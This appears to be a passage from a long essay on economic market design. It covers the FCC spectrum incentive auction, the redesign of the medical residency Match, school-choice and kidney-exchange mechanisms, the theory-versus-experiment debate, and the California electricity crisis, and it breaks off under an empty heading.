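After the iPhone appeared in 2007, demand for mobile data grew rapidly, while fewer people watched television through an aerial. The FCC wanted to move spectrum from broadcasters to mobile companies but did not know how much to move. That depended on the price at which each of about 2,400 television stations would give up its channel and on how much mobile companies would pay for the spectrum.

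In 2012, Congress authorised a two-sided auction. The FCC set a target for the amount of spectrum to clear and then ran a reverse auction, in which it was the buyer. It offered each station a high price for its broadcast rights and gradually lowered the offer. A station could leave at any time and continue broadcasting, possibly on a different channel. When a station no longer fit into the remaining channels, its price stopped falling and the FCC bought its rights at that price.

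The FCC then offered the cleared spectrum to mobile companies in an ascending auction. If their bids covered the broadcasters' price and certain other costs, and met a minimum standard, the sale went ahead. If not, the FCC lowered the target and tried again. It took four attempts, according to the FCC's published results:

| Stage | Spectrum to clear (megahertz) | Price of clearing it | Mobile companies' bids |
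|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 2 | 114 | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 3 | 108 | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 4 | 84 | $10.1 billion | $19.8 billion |

Some analysts had expected mobile companies to bid $60 billion or more. They bid less than a third of that, but the auction still worked. If the FCC had used such a forecast to fix the amount of spectrum in advance, it might have promised broadcasters far more money than it could raise. Instead, the auction determined how much spectrum moved from television to mobile use, as Milgrom explains in the Technology Policy Institute conversation. The wrong forecasts disappointed some station owners and perhaps lengthened the process, but they did not lead to a bad purchase.

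The rule that buyers must cover the sellers' price protects the government from a loss, but it can prevent worthwhile trades, as Myerson and Satterthwaite proved for a single buyer and seller.

Other predictions were still essential. Two stations too close together cannot use the same channel, so engineers had to predict which pairs would interfere. The FCC then had to check repeatedly whether the remaining stations would fit into the remaining channels. This is a version of a famously hard mathematical problem, colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. The North American version had about 130,000 connections, and Milgrom needed answers within a minute. The computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown cut the median time from over five minutes to a seventh of a second.

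Milgrom also designed the auction to tolerate slow computation. If a check ran out of time, the station's price stayed where it was. The FCC might then pay too much for a station, but it would never promise a broadcaster a channel it could not provide.

The reverse auction is obviously strategy-proof in Li's sense. A station owner who would sell for $5 million should stay in while the offer is above that and leave when it falls below. Milgrom adds that no group of bidders can all do better by departing from this strategy together. But the result assumes that each station is a separate bidder. Someone who owns several might gain overall by keeping one out of the auction so that the FCC has to pay more for the others.

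Milgrom and his colleagues later simulated the auction using station values inferred from the actual bids. They found that the auction was highly efficient and that the FCC paid broadcasters much less than it could have expected to pay under a generalised form of Vickrey's second-price auction. This is useful evidence about values that nobody can observe, though it comes from the auction's designers.

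### American auctions up to 2026

Congress let the FCC's general authority to hold spectrum auctions lapse in March 2023. A budget law of July 2025 restored it until September 2034 and required the government to find at least 800 megahertz of spectrum to sell.

A separate law of December 2024 had already required the FCC to sell unused licences in a group of mobile frequencies called AWS-3, partly to pay for removing Chinese equipment from American phone networks. The FCC scheduled bidding to start in June 2026.

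Many of these licences had been given up after the original AWS-3 auction, which had raised a record $45 billion or so by early 2015. Two companies in which the satellite broadcaster Dish held 85% stakes had claimed about $3.3 billion in small-business discounts. The FCC refused the discounts because it decided that Dish controlled both companies, and they gave up some 200 of the licences they had won. The FCC had been running spectrum auctions for twenty years and was still learning how bidders would use its rules.

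## Matching doctors, pupils and kidney donors

Spectrum auctions use prices to decide who gets what, but not all institutions do. American hospitals set new doctors' salaries before they know whom they will hire, state schools charge nothing, and US law forbids the sale of kidneys. Economists have helped write the allocation rules in all three cases, and the results are the rest of the evidence for premise 2.

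### Hiring doctors two years early

American doctors begin their careers with a residency, a period of paid hospital work under supervision. The economist Alvin Roth, who led a redesign of the market for residents in the 1990s and shared the 2012 Nobel prize in economics, tells the market's history in *The Economist as Engineer* (2002). Hospitals competed for good students by making offers a little earlier than their rivals. By the 1940s they were hiring students two years before graduation. At that point the hospitals knew little about how well these students would do, and the students had seen too little medicine to know what kind of doctor they wanted to be.

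In 1945 the medical schools agreed to withhold transcripts and reference letters until a set date. This stopped the early hiring but created a new problem. A student who had one offer and was on the waiting list for a better job wanted to delay answering as long as possible. Waiting lists therefore hardly moved until the deadline, when everyone had to decide in a hurry. Many regretted their decisions, and some went back on them.

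After several years of adjusting the deadlines, the profession set up a national clearinghouse in the early 1950s. Students and hospitals still arranged their own interviews, but each then sent a ranked list to a central office, which assigned students to hospitals. From 1951 into the 1970s, this procedure filled more than 95% of the positions. Its operator is now called the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), and doctors call the procedure "the Match".

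Economists can take no credit for the Match's first decades. The mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley did not publish the theory of such procedures until 1962, and Roth showed in 1984 that the Match had been using a version of their procedure, deferred acceptance, since 1951.

### Deferred acceptance by hand

Suppose three doctors apply to three hospitals, each with one place. They submit these rankings:

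| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | City | Lake | Hill |
| Ben | City | Hill | Lake |
| Cho | Lake | City | Hill |
| City | Cho | Ben | Ana |
| Lake | Ana | Cho | Ben |
| Hill | Ana | Ben | Cho |

In the version where doctors make the proposals, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Ana and Ben apply to City, and Cho applies to Lake. City prefers Ben, so it holds his application and rejects Ana. Lake holds Cho's.
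2. Ana applies to Lake, which prefers her to Cho. Lake holds Ana's application and rejects Cho.
3. Cho applies to City, which prefers Cho to Ben. City holds Cho's application and rejects Ben.
4. Ben applies to Hill, which has no other applicant. Nobody has any further applications to make, so the matches become final.

Ana goes to Lake, Ben to Hill and Cho to City. This matching is stable, meaning that no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to the match they got. Ana and Ben would rather be at City, but City has its first choice, Cho. Cho would rather be at Lake, but Lake has its first choice, Ana.

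The same reasoning works for any set of rankings. A doctor who prefers another hospital must already have applied there and been turned down. The hospital rejected the doctor only because it had someone it liked better, and since then it has either kept that person or replaced them with someone it prefers.

Waiting until the end to accept anyone is essential. Under a different rule, called immediate acceptance, every acceptance is final immediately. Boston assigned children to schools this way until the mid-2000s. With the same rankings, City takes Ben in the first round and Lake takes Cho. Ana then applies to Lake, finds it full, and ends up at Hill, her last choice. If she had ranked Lake first, Lake would have taken her instead of Cho.

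But ranking Lake first could also be a mistake. If Ben had put Hill first, Ana would have been City's only applicant in the first round, and an honest list would have got her the job she most wanted. To choose the best list under immediate acceptance, Ana has to forecast what Ben will do. Cho has to forecast what Ana will do, because if Ana ranks Lake first, Cho will end up at Hill unless Cho has ranked City first.

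Under deferred acceptance, Ana can rank her choices honestly. She gets Lake if Ben ranks City first, and City if he ranks Hill first. Like a bidder in a second-price auction, she doesn't need to forecast what others will do. Some applicants misreport their preferences anyway. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof only for the side that makes the proposals. Roth proved that no procedure that always produces a stable matching can make honesty the best strategy for both doctors and hospitals.

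### Why stability matters

Under immediate acceptance, Ana is matched with Hill, but she prefers Lake, and Lake prefers her to Cho. She could discover this with a phone call, and Lake might then find an excuse to drop Cho. If this happens often, people will start making deals before the clearinghouse runs, and early hiring will return.

British medicine provided a rough test, because several regions set up their own clearinghouses. Newcastle's multiplied the doctor's and the hospital's rankings of each other and made the matches with the lowest scores first. A doctor and a hospital that ranked each other fourth scored 16, so the hospital could instead be matched with its fifteenth choice if that doctor had ranked it first, for a score of 15. Roth lists two British clearinghouses that produced stable matchings, in Cardiff and, from 1969, in Edinburgh, and both survived. Of six that did not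 produce stable matchings, four failed. The two that survived were small, and each served the graduates of a single medical school.

The regions differed in other ways, so John Kagel and Roth compared the Edinburgh and Newcastle procedures in a laboratory. They divided each group of twelve people into firms and workers, who earned between $4 and $16 for finding a match but lost $1 or $2 if they agreed to it early. After some practice without a clearinghouse, early deals were costing each group about $8 a round. The experimenters then gave each group one of the two clearinghouses. Ten rounds later, people were making fewer early deals under Edinburgh's rules, but not under Newcastle's. Since nothing else differed between the groups, this is good evidence that the procedure matters.

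### Couples and a crisis of confidence

The Match began to lose participants in the 1970s, especially married couples who wanted jobs in the same city. Until 1983, each couple had to name a "leading member". The Match placed that person first, then searched for a nearby job for the other. One partner might get an excellent job in Boston and the other a poor one, when both would have preferred good jobs in New York. If the New York hospitals also wanted them, the couple and the hospitals had a reason to bypass the Match. Many couples did so until a rule change allowed them to rank pairs of jobs.

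Confidence in the Match then fell more generally in the mid-1990s. Students suspected that it favoured hospitals and that they could do better by submitting tactical lists. Both suspicions had some support in theory, because the Match used the version of deferred acceptance in which hospitals propose.

Suppose Dan prefers North to South, and Eve prefers South to North. North prefers Eve, and South prefers Dan. If the doctors propose, both get their first choice, but if the hospitals propose, both hospitals get their first choice and both doctors get their second. Both results are stable. When the hospitals propose, Dan can also gain by listing only North. He then rejects South, which makes an offer to Eve. She accepts and rejects North, which then makes an offer to Dan. But a doctor who tries this without knowing the other rankings may end up with no job.

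The NRMP hired Roth in 1995 to design a new algorithm and compare it with the old one. *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, by Roth and Peranson, describes the work. Theory shows that in a simple market, the doctor-proposing version gives every doctor the best job they could have in any stable matching, but it doesn't show how many doctors would be affected by switching to that version.

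When couples take part, a stable matching may not exist. Suppose Fay and Gus will accept jobs only as a pair, with Fay at North and Gus at South. Ivy, a single applicant, prefers North to South. North prefers Fay to Ivy, but South prefers Ivy to Gus.

- If the couple has both jobs, South would rather have Ivy, who has no job and would accept.
- If Ivy is at South, the couple cannot take their pair of jobs, so North is empty and she would rather move there.
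- If Ivy is at North, South is empty. The couple can take both jobs, because North prefers Fay to Ivy.

When couples look for jobs together, every possible arrangement may give someone a reason to change it. About 1,000 of the more than 20,000 applicants each year applied as couples, and some others needed two linked jobs, so Roth and Peranson could not assume that the theorems on stable matching would hold.

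### Simulating the new Match

They built an algorithm that starts with doctors' applications and repairs instabilities one at a time. Then they ran both algorithms on the lists that applicants and hospitals had submitted in five earlier years:

| Year | Applicants | Different result under the new algorithm | Better for the applicant | Worse for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20,071 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
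| 1993 | 20,916 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 1994 | 22,353 | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| 1995 | 22,937 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 1996 | 24,749 | 21 | 12 | 9 |

The change would have affected 91 of about 111,000 applicants, or roughly one in 1,200. Of those 91, 26 would have done worse. None would have done worse in a market without couples or other linked jobs, so the 26 are a measure of how far the real market departed from the simple theory.

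Roth and Peranson also varied the order in which the new algorithm processed applicants. Most of these changes made no difference to the result, and none affected more than 12 people. The algorithm always found a stable matching. They decided to process single applicants before couples because the algorithm then got stuck in loops less often.

But hospitals and students had written these lists under the old rules. If students had been submitting tactical lists, they might write different ones for the new algorithm, which would make the forecast wrong. Lucas identified the same problem in economic policy.

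To check, Roth and Peranson simulated markets in which they knew everyone's true preferences. When tastes were unrelated and doctors ranked very many hospitals, the choice between stable matchings changed the jobs of more than 90% of doctors in a market with 500 doctors and 500 hospitals. But real applicants rank only hospitals that have interviewed them, usually fewer than 15. With short lists, the share of doctors affected shrank quickly as the market grew, and became about as small as in the real data. The small effect in the real Match therefore did not depend on students having hidden their preferences.

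The simulations amount to a conditional forecast inside a design. Roth and Peranson had to assume that couples would remain a small part of the market and that doctors would keep interviewing at only a few hospitals, but they did not need to know who would apply in future or where anyone would want to work.

The forecast also made the change easier to accept by showing hospitals that they had little to lose. The NRMP's board voted for the new algorithm in May 1997, and the NRMP first used it in March 1998. According to Roth, the algorithm's first few years went very smoothly.

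The Match is now about twice as large. According to the NRMP's *CEO Message 2025-2026* (2026), hospitals offered 44,344 positions in 2026. The algorithm filled 93.5% of them, and a follow-up round brought the total above 99%. These figures are weak evidence of the quality of the matches, because there are more applicants than places and hospitals could fill most jobs under almost any rules. Hospitals have not gone back to hiring two years early, which is better evidence of success.

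### Does the Match hold down pay?

Hospitals set salaries before the match, and applicants take them into account when they rank jobs. The resulting matching is stable given those salaries, but stability does not guarantee that pay is fair or competitive, just as a second-price auction does not guarantee the seller a particular revenue.

In 2002 three former residents sued the NRMP and many other organisations, claiming that the Match kept wages down. Congress exempted the Match from antitrust law in 2004, and a judge dismissed the case that August. The residents appealed without success.

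The economists Jeremy Bulow and Jonathan Levin later gave the complaint some theoretical support. In an ordinary market, a hospital can raise its offer to win over one outstanding doctor. In the Match, it posts a salary before it knows whom it will get and must pay any increase to whoever fills the job, so it has less reason to bid up pay.

Roth lists several replies on *Al Roth's Game Theory, Experimental Economics, and Market Design Page*. Fuhito Kojima showed that the effect may disappear when hospitals hire more than one doctor. Muriel Niederle and Roth found no difference in pay between medical subspecialties that used a match for advanced training and those that did not. When the match for gastroenterologists collapsed in the late 1990s, their pay did not rise.

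Roth has an interest in defending a system he designed. The evidence from subspecialties is still useful, but it supports only a narrow conclusion. The House Judiciary Committee's *Medical Mis-Match* (2026), an interim staff report, says that more than 95% of hospitals pay all new residents the same starting salary, whatever their specialty. If hospitals set pay by year of training, abandoning the match in one subspecialty may have little effect on pay, even if abandoning it everywhere would have more.

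The committee's staff blame the Match for low pay, long hours and the shortage of doctors. They compare residents' average salary of $66,712 in 2024 with a median of $132,050 for nurse practitioners, who did not go to medical school. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of the Match, because residents also receive training that they need for a medical licence and might accept low pay in an open market too.

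The NRMP (2025) replied in a December letter that it neither sets salaries nor stops applicants from negotiating. It attributed low pay to federal funding rules and to a nearly fixed number of places with too many applicants. The committee's staff dispute the point about negotiation, because applicants must accept the job the Match gives them or risk a ban from future matches. They seem right that this requirement weakens an applicant's bargaining position even if the rules allow negotiation, but how much it lowers pay is unclear.

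Members of Congress introduced a House bill to repeal the exemption in April 2025 and a Senate version in April 2026. The Senate bill would leave the Match in place, according to Senator Mike Lee's office in *Lee Introduces Restoring Rights of Medical Residents Act* (2026). Both bills were still in committee in June 2026, according to entries for the *Restoring Rights of Medical Residents Act* on the bill trackers Congress Docket (2026) and wtfvote.us (2025).

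Two newer lawsuits concern the websites through which students apply for interviews. In *Congestion (and lawsuits) in applications for medical residency* (2026), Roth explains that electronic applications have overloaded this earlier stage. One plaintiff, a doctor, says she spent $1,691 on 81 applications. The Match solved the problem of hurried offers, but its rules take effect only after the interviews.

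### School places in Boston and New York

In school choice, a school's "preferences" are usually priorities the city sets, such as priority for children who live nearby or have a sibling there. Under Boston's immediate-acceptance rule, a popular school could fill all its places with children who had ranked it first. Families wasted their second choice if they used it on another popular school, as Ana did with Lake.

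Some parents understood this and met to discuss tactics, but others did not. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) reports that 2,910 of 15,135 pupils (19%) put two such oversubscribed schools at the top of their lists, and that 782 of these pupils ended up without a place at any school they had listed. Some would have missed out under any rules, because popular schools had too few places. In 2005 the city decided to switch to deferred acceptance, partly so that families who did not know the tactics would no longer be at a disadvantage.

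New York's problem was more like that of the hospitals in the 1940s. More than 90,000 pupils a year applied to its high schools, which made their own offers. Some pupils held several offers while others waited, and about 30,000 ended up at a school they had not listed. The city introduced a system based on deferred acceptance for pupils entering in 2004. In its first year, the number who ended up at a school they had not listed fell to about 3,000, as Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth reported in *The New York City High School Match* (2005).

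The new algorithm was only part of the reason for this, since the city also let pupils list twelve programmes instead of five. Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak (2017), in *The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment*, used pupils' rankings to estimate how much they valued different schools. The new system scored 80 on a scale where 0 means sending everyone to a neighbourhood school and 100 means the best possible assignment for pupils overall. Coordinating the offers mattered much more than any further refinement of the algorithm would.

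Pupils can list only twelve programmes, so some still have to forecast. A pupil who likes twenty has to guess which are realistic before deciding which to leave out.

### Swapping kidneys

Many people with kidney failure have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney but is medically incompatible. Suppose Joan has blood type A and her husband has type B, while Raj has type B and his sister has type A. Joan's husband can give a kidney to Raj, and Raj's sister can give one to Joan.

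Surgeons had arranged a few such exchanges before Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver worked out how to organise them on a larger scale. In 2005 they helped found the New England Program for Kidney Exchange with doctors in Boston. The law was uncertain until 2007, when Congress made clear that an exchange does not count as a sale.

The organisers also had to plan for donors who changed their minds. If Raj received his kidney first, his sister could refuse to give hers, and Joan would have no kidney and no donor left to offer in another exchange. Surgeons therefore performed the operations at the same time. This limited the size of an exchange, since even a swap between two pairs requires four operations.

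Chains that start with someone who wants to help a stranger ease this limit. That donor gives a kidney to Joan, and Joan's husband later gives one to Raj. If Joan's husband backs out, Raj doesn't get that kidney, but his sister can still offer hers in another exchange. Roth and his colleagues suggested in 2006 that the operations need not be simultaneous, and a chain that began the following year led to ten transplants. The organisers had to work out what would happen if a donor backed out, but they didn't need to predict which donors would do so.

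American hospitals now carry out more than 1,000 exchange transplants a year, but could do many more. *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) estimated that fixing the market's problems would increase the number by 30% to 63%. Hospitals were arranging most exchanges among their own patients instead of using the national programmes.

Suppose one hospital has two pairs who can swap with each other. Another has two pairs who cannot, but each could swap with a different pair from the first hospital. If the first hospital arranges its own swap, two patients receive kidneys. If it enters both pairs in a national programme, four could. But its own two patients get transplants either way, and joining the programme means extra cost and work. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend requiring hospitals to take part or rewarding them for the pairs they submit, and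 changing how they are paid. Rules that give every patient and donor a reason to be honest are not enough if hospitals decide which pairs take part.

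## Why some designed markets worked and others failed

The record of spectrum auctions and matching markets supports premise 2, that economists design some institutions well. Premise 3, that they could do so without being able to forecast well, depends on why those institutions worked, and researchers disagree about that. If theorists worked out in advance how bidders would behave, the auctions relied heavily on prediction. If experimenters instead found the rules that worked by trial, the designers needed less foresight, but every new market may need new trials.

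### The case for theory

*Analyzing the Airwaves Auction* (McAfee and McMillan 1996) treats the American spectrum auctions as a case study in applying economic theory. Both men had advised on the design. In a passage that Alexandrova and Northcott quote, they wrote that the FCC preferred the new simultaneous auction to familiar formats because theorists predicted it would produce more competitive bidding and a better match of licences to firms.

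Theory did help with particular decisions. McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie recount in *The Greatest Auction in History* Milgrom's argument for making each new bid beat the last by a large increment. With an increment of 10%, the wrong company can win only if the two highest values are within about 10% of each other, and the loss is no more than about 10%. If the chance of a contest that close is also about 10%, the average loss is at most about 1%. Halving the increment would reduce this to 0.25% but roughly double the length of the auction. Most of the economists found the argument convincing, but the FCC remained wary of large increments.

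In theory, bidding discounts were also a cheap way to help small businesses and firms owned by women or minorities. Suppose an established company values a licence at $10 million and a small firm values it at $7 million. In an ascending auction, the small firm drops out at $7 million, and the established company pays about that. If the small firm gets a 25% discount, it can bid up to $9.3 million. It still loses, but its rival now pays about $9.3 million, so the discount raises revenue. With a 40% discount, the small firm can bid up to $11.7 million. The established company stops at $10 million, and the small firm wins but pays only $6 million after the discount.

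The right discount therefore depends on how far behind the small firms are, which the FCC didn't know. In its first auction of paging licences it offered 25%, and no favoured firm won anything. When it raised the discount to 40% in the second, favoured firms won every licence that carried it. The larger discount may not be the only reason, because firms also had more time to prepare for the second auction, and some seem to have been set up to claim the discount.

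Theorists could also see why a bad design would fail. In the 1980s the Pentagon tried to make weapons cheaper by splitting orders between two manufacturers, with the larger share going to the lower bidder. Suppose it orders ten submarines that cost $1 billion each to build. The low bidder builds six and the high bidder four, each at its own price. If your rival bids $1.2 billion per submarine, bidding slightly less earns you a profit of just under 6 × $0.2 billion = $1.2 billion, while bidding $2 billion earns you 4 × $1 billion = $4 billion. McMillan (2003), in *Market Design*, reports that theorists pointed out this flaw at a conference in 1986. Three years later, the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that the policy had failed because it encouraged companies to game their prices.

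### Roth's suspension bridge

Roth gives theory an essential but smaller part. He compares market design to building suspension bridges. In the simplest model of a bridge, gravity is the only force and the beams are perfectly rigid. Engineers start from this model, but they also have to know about metals, soil and the sideways force of wind and water. They can't answer many of these questions with equations alone, so they use physical models and computers. This work has let them build longer and stronger bridges on the same basic model.

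Roth and Peranson's simulations did the same job for the Match, where the theorems did not cover couples.

Roth adds a warning from the history of surgery. In England, surgeons belonged to the same company as barbers until 1745, which made some sense because barbers knew how to keep blades sharp and stop bleeding. Surgery improved when surgeons became more closely connected with medicine and biology. Roth thinks market design will become reliable only if designers publish what they did and what they learned, including the untidy details.

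An engineer designing a bridge can work out the effects of gravity and wind separately and add them up, because gravity pulls the same way whether or not the wind blows. A market designer can do the same with rules only if each rule has the same effect when other rules change, which may not be true.

### Models as open formulas

Alexandrova and Northcott argue that the rules of the spectrum auctions did not behave like this. They want to explain how models can help people build a working market even though everyone knows the models' assumptions are false. They reject four existing answers.

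The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that a model applies to a situation if the relevant assumptions are true there. If real bidders have limited budgets and the model ignores this, an economist can add budget limits to the model and check that the result still holds. But in 1994 nobody could build a model of the spectrum auctions that was realistic enough for this check.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright suggested that scientists use models to discover stable tendencies, which she calls capacities. For example, negative charges tend to push each other apart even when a stronger force holds them together. If auction rules had capacities, a designer could study each rule alone and then combine them. Suppose open bidding alone raises revenue by $10 million and package bids alone raise it by $5 million. If these effects added up, using both rules would raise revenue by $15 million. But in Plott's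 test beds, the effect of one rule depended on the others, so using both rules in this example might raise revenue by only $2 million, or reduce it.

Economists expect open bidding to reduce the winner's curse. But Alexandrova (2008), in *What Experimental Economics Teaches Us About Models*, cites Plott, who wrote in 1997, three years after the first auction, that nobody knew what effect the curse would have when companies made a sequence of bids for complementary licences.

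The remaining two answers are vaguer. Robert Sugden thinks a model is an imaginary world that economists find credible, given what they already know. Alexandrova and Northcott reply that nobody already knew enough to tell which auction would work best. Newton da Costa and Steven French think a model shares part of the structure of the real world. Alexandrova and Northcott reply that a model can resemble the world in ways that do not matter.

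They propose instead that a model supplies an "open formula", a causal claim with a blank in it. An example is "first-price auctions cause people to bid less than their true values under conditions ___". A designer uses it in three steps:

1. Choose a cause and an effect from the model.
2. Fill in the blank with conditions under which the cause might have that effect. These can include things the model ignores, such as the software, and can leave out some of the model's assumptions.
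3. Find or build a real setting in which the cause does have the effect.

The third step is the hard one, and in the spectrum auctions the test beds provided it. Alexandrova adds that a useful experiment's conditions must differ from the model's assumptions. If they were identical, the result could be deduced without running the experiment.

A market's rules can matter more than its number of traders. In Agoric's interview *Computational Microeconomics Part 2*, the experimental economist Kevin McCabe describes a famous trial by Vernon Smith. Theorists at the time thought that a perfectly competitive market needed an almost infinite number of buyers and sellers. Smith had six or eight people trade under a simplified version of the New York Stock Exchange's rules, and the market still reached the competitive result.

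### Was there progress in theory?

Alexandrova and Northcott argue that the auctions' success is evidence for the complete package of rules and software, but gives no reason to think that auction theory has come closer to the truth. The experiments confirmed that one particular set of rules, run on particular software, would produce a quick and efficient sale, and no auction model contained that claim.

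Alexandrova and Northcott compare the auction designers with a Formula One team. Rival teams know much the same physics, but the ones with the biggest testing budgets usually win. Their cars get faster during the season because the engineers learn to apply what they know, and some of what they learn becomes useless when the regulations change. Similarly, the designers of the New Zealand and American auctions had much the same theory available. Alexandrova and Northcott accept that good design needs theory, but they think new theory has scientific value only if it helps the engineers. In *It's Just a Feeling*, they argue that economic models do not explain.

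Defenders of theory admit its limits. McAfee and colleagues say the economists' role was never to prove that one auction was best, and they call theory "a guide, not a destination". McMillan accepts that anyone who uses theory in policy has to extrapolate from it. Each side also had a stake in its own account. McMillan's first article on the auctions grew out of a report that helped the FCC explain its decisions, and Plott, who wrote the main account of the experiments, also ran them.

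The philosopher Philippe van Basshuysen, in *How to Build an Institution* (2020), objects that his colleagues drew general lessons from a single case. He studied the Match and found economists doing three jobs. As designers, they use models to define goals precisely and find out which goals are compatible. As engineers, they run experiments and simulations. As plumbers, they put the rules into practice, repair them and deal with problems such as participants' distrust. In a blog post, *Market design in Philosophy of the Social Sciences, by Philippe van Basshuysen* (2020), Roth drew attention to the article and remarked on how differently some philosophers and market designers see the field.

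The first job van Basshuysen describes gives theory a role that the open-formula account largely leaves out. Gale and Shapley's definition of stability gave Roth a precise goal. It also took theory to prove that every stable procedure gives someone on one side or the other a reason to lie, since no number of experiments could have proved it.

Alexandrova and Northcott also seem to underestimate how well some designs work outside the market they were built for. According to Roth, by 2002 the algorithm he and Peranson built for doctors had been adopted by American dentists, pharmacists and psychologists and by Canadian lawyers. Its use in so many professions suggests that its designers had understood something general. Matching algorithms may transfer more easily than auction designs because participants do little except submit a list, which leaves fewer ways for the rules to interact. The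 open-formula account therefore fits the auctions better than the Match.

### Making people behave as the model assumes

Designers can also deal with a false assumption by trying to make it true. Guala (2007), in *How to Do Things with Experimental Economics*, divides experimental economists into "testers" and "builders", and illustrates the difference with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. Standard theory predicts that both will be selfish, yet many people cooperate. A tester concludes that the theory is wrong, while a builder notices that many others are selfish and asks which conditions would lead everyone to be selfish, as the theory predicts.

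For a market designer, economic rationality is fragile, and people show it only in the right conditions. Designers can encourage it with clear rules, simple tasks, practice and advice. Ken Binmore, who designed Britain's 2000 auction of mobile licences with Paul Klemperer, said that bidding well required no great skill, and that every company had a "pet game theorist" anyway. Some economists were therefore predicting what rational bidders would do while others advised the bidders to do it, an advantage that recession forecasters don't have.

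Companies in an open auction learn from one another's bids, so one irrational bidder can mislead the rest. Companies may also hire advisers to help them exploit the rules. Klemperer argues in *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (2002) that designers should worry most about collusion and about rules that keep bidders away. He considers good design mostly elementary economics, and most of the advanced literature on auctions of secondary importance. California's electricity market had trouble with both the wider context and political pressure, and *Using and Abusing Economic Theory* (Klemperer, 2002) argues that economists who advise governments pay too little attention to them.

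### The California electricity crisis

California's legislature voted in 1996 to open the state's electricity industry to competition, and the new market began operating in 1998. Four features of it proved important:

- The big private utilities sold many of their power stations and bought most of the electricity they needed in daily and hourly auctions.
- All successful sellers in an auction received the same price, set by the most expensive offer needed to meet demand.
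- The utilities had little freedom to fix prices in advance through long-term contracts.
- Most customers paid a retail price that the state had frozen.

To see how a seller could exploit this, suppose California needs 100 units of electricity and every power station can produce a unit for $30. One company can supply 30 units and its rivals 80. If everyone offers power at cost, the price is $30. But if the company asks for $250, the state still has to buy 20 units from it, because the rivals can supply only 80. Every seller then gets $250 a unit. The company makes a profit of 20 × $220 = $4,400 without colluding with anyone, and buyers pay $25,000 instead of $3,000. On a mild day, when the state needs only 75 units, the company would sell nothing at that price.

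The frozen retail price made this easier because households had no reason to use less power when it became scarce. The shortage of long-term contracts also made it easier. Suppose the company had already promised to deliver 25 units at $35 each. If it offered its power at cost, it would make 25 × $5 = $125. If it pushed the price up to $250, it would supply only 20 units itself and have to buy the other five at $250 to keep its promise, losing $975 overall.

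In the summer of 2000, hot weather, expensive natural gas and a drought that reduced hydroelectric power made electricity scarce. The economists Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak estimated that wholesale spending rose from $2.0 billion the previous summer to $9.0 billion. They attributed 59% of the increase to market power, the ability of sellers to push prices above the competitive level.

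Traders found other loopholes. In a scheme that staff at the energy company Enron called "Death Star", they scheduled power to travel in a loop and were paid for relieving network congestion, although they had relieved none. To avoid a price cap, they also bought power in California, sent it out of the state on paper and sold it back.

The utilities had to buy power at these prices and sell it at the frozen ones. California had rolling blackouts in early 2001, and its largest utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, filed for bankruptcy that April. The state began buying power and signed long-term contracts worth about $40 billion. Prices fell in mid-2001, when gas became cheaper and federal regulators limited electricity prices across the western states.

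### Economists or politicians?

Roth calls California's mixture of regulated and unregulated prices an "unworkable hybrid" and points out that economists helped design only parts of it. McMillan also thinks politicians sometimes overruled the economics. He quotes Paul Joskow, an expert on electricity markets, who accepted that ignorance played some part in the bad decisions but wrote that "more often it was private financial interests". Joskow wrote this in February 2000, before the crisis, so he was not making excuses for it afterwards.

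This defence is plausible, but economists should use it with care. If they take credit for every success and blame politicians for every failure, premise 2 becomes as hard to refute as Lerner's rule. Politicians interfered with the spectrum auctions too. McMillan says that the designers knew companies might default if they could pay in instalments, but that the FCC had to allow instalments for political reasons. The resulting defaults damaged one class of licences, whereas the mistakes in California threatened a whole state's power supply.

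Designers can also expect political compromise, which belongs in the range *T* in the notation used for the cake. Guala gives the example of an auction that relies on high entry fees to stop bidders from dropping out. Officials worried that nobody will enter may negotiate the fees down, and this seemingly small concession can cost billions. Economists who recommend a set of rules should therefore work out what will happen if a government adopts only some of them.

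Understanding the danger in California required no advanced theory. The main failure seems to have been that nobody had both the knowledge and the authority to fix all the rules together. There was also some warning in the market's first two years. Borenstein and colleagues found that prices in that period were close to competitive in months of low demand but not in the high-demand summer months, so anyone who judged the design by its quieter months would have thought it was working.

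### Are the successes typical?

*Building economic machines* (Guala 2001) describes the FCC's auctions as one of the few widely acclaimed and imitated cases of economic engineering. Citing the same few cases repeatedly can give a misleading impression of how often such designs work. If economists helped design 20 institutions and five worked well, a textbook that described those five and one famous failure would suggest a success rate of 83%, when the true rate was 25%. To estimate the real rate, researchers would need a list of designs compiled before anyone knew the results.

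McMillan calls the sale of spectrum "a special case" because it needs far fewer supporting rules than a stock market or a labour market. More than a hundred countries privatised state-owned companies in the 1980s and 1990s, but theory had little influence on how most of them did it, and even less on China's economic reforms. The most important feature of China's reforms was new firms owned by village governments, and the success of these firms surprised the reformers.

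Bank regulation and monetary unions are also examples. Before 2008, international rules let banks hold less capital against assets that regulators treated as safe. This gave banks a reason to favour those assets, which included highly rated mortgage securities that later lost much of their value. The founders of the euro told member governments to keep deficits below 3% of national output and not to expect rescue from one another. But France and Germany exceeded the limit in the early 2000s without being fined, and other members lent Greece money in 2010 to avert a default.

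A fair count has to apply the same standard to successes and failures. Politicians and officials may have designed the failed institutions, and many economists warned against the euro, but non-economists also shaped the successes. Doctors set up the Match decades before Roth improved it, and Congress decided to hold spectrum auctions. Premise 2 still holds, since it requires only that economists design some institutions well. But it is a poor guide to whether a new design will work unless the new case resembles the successful ones.

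### What the designers had to predict

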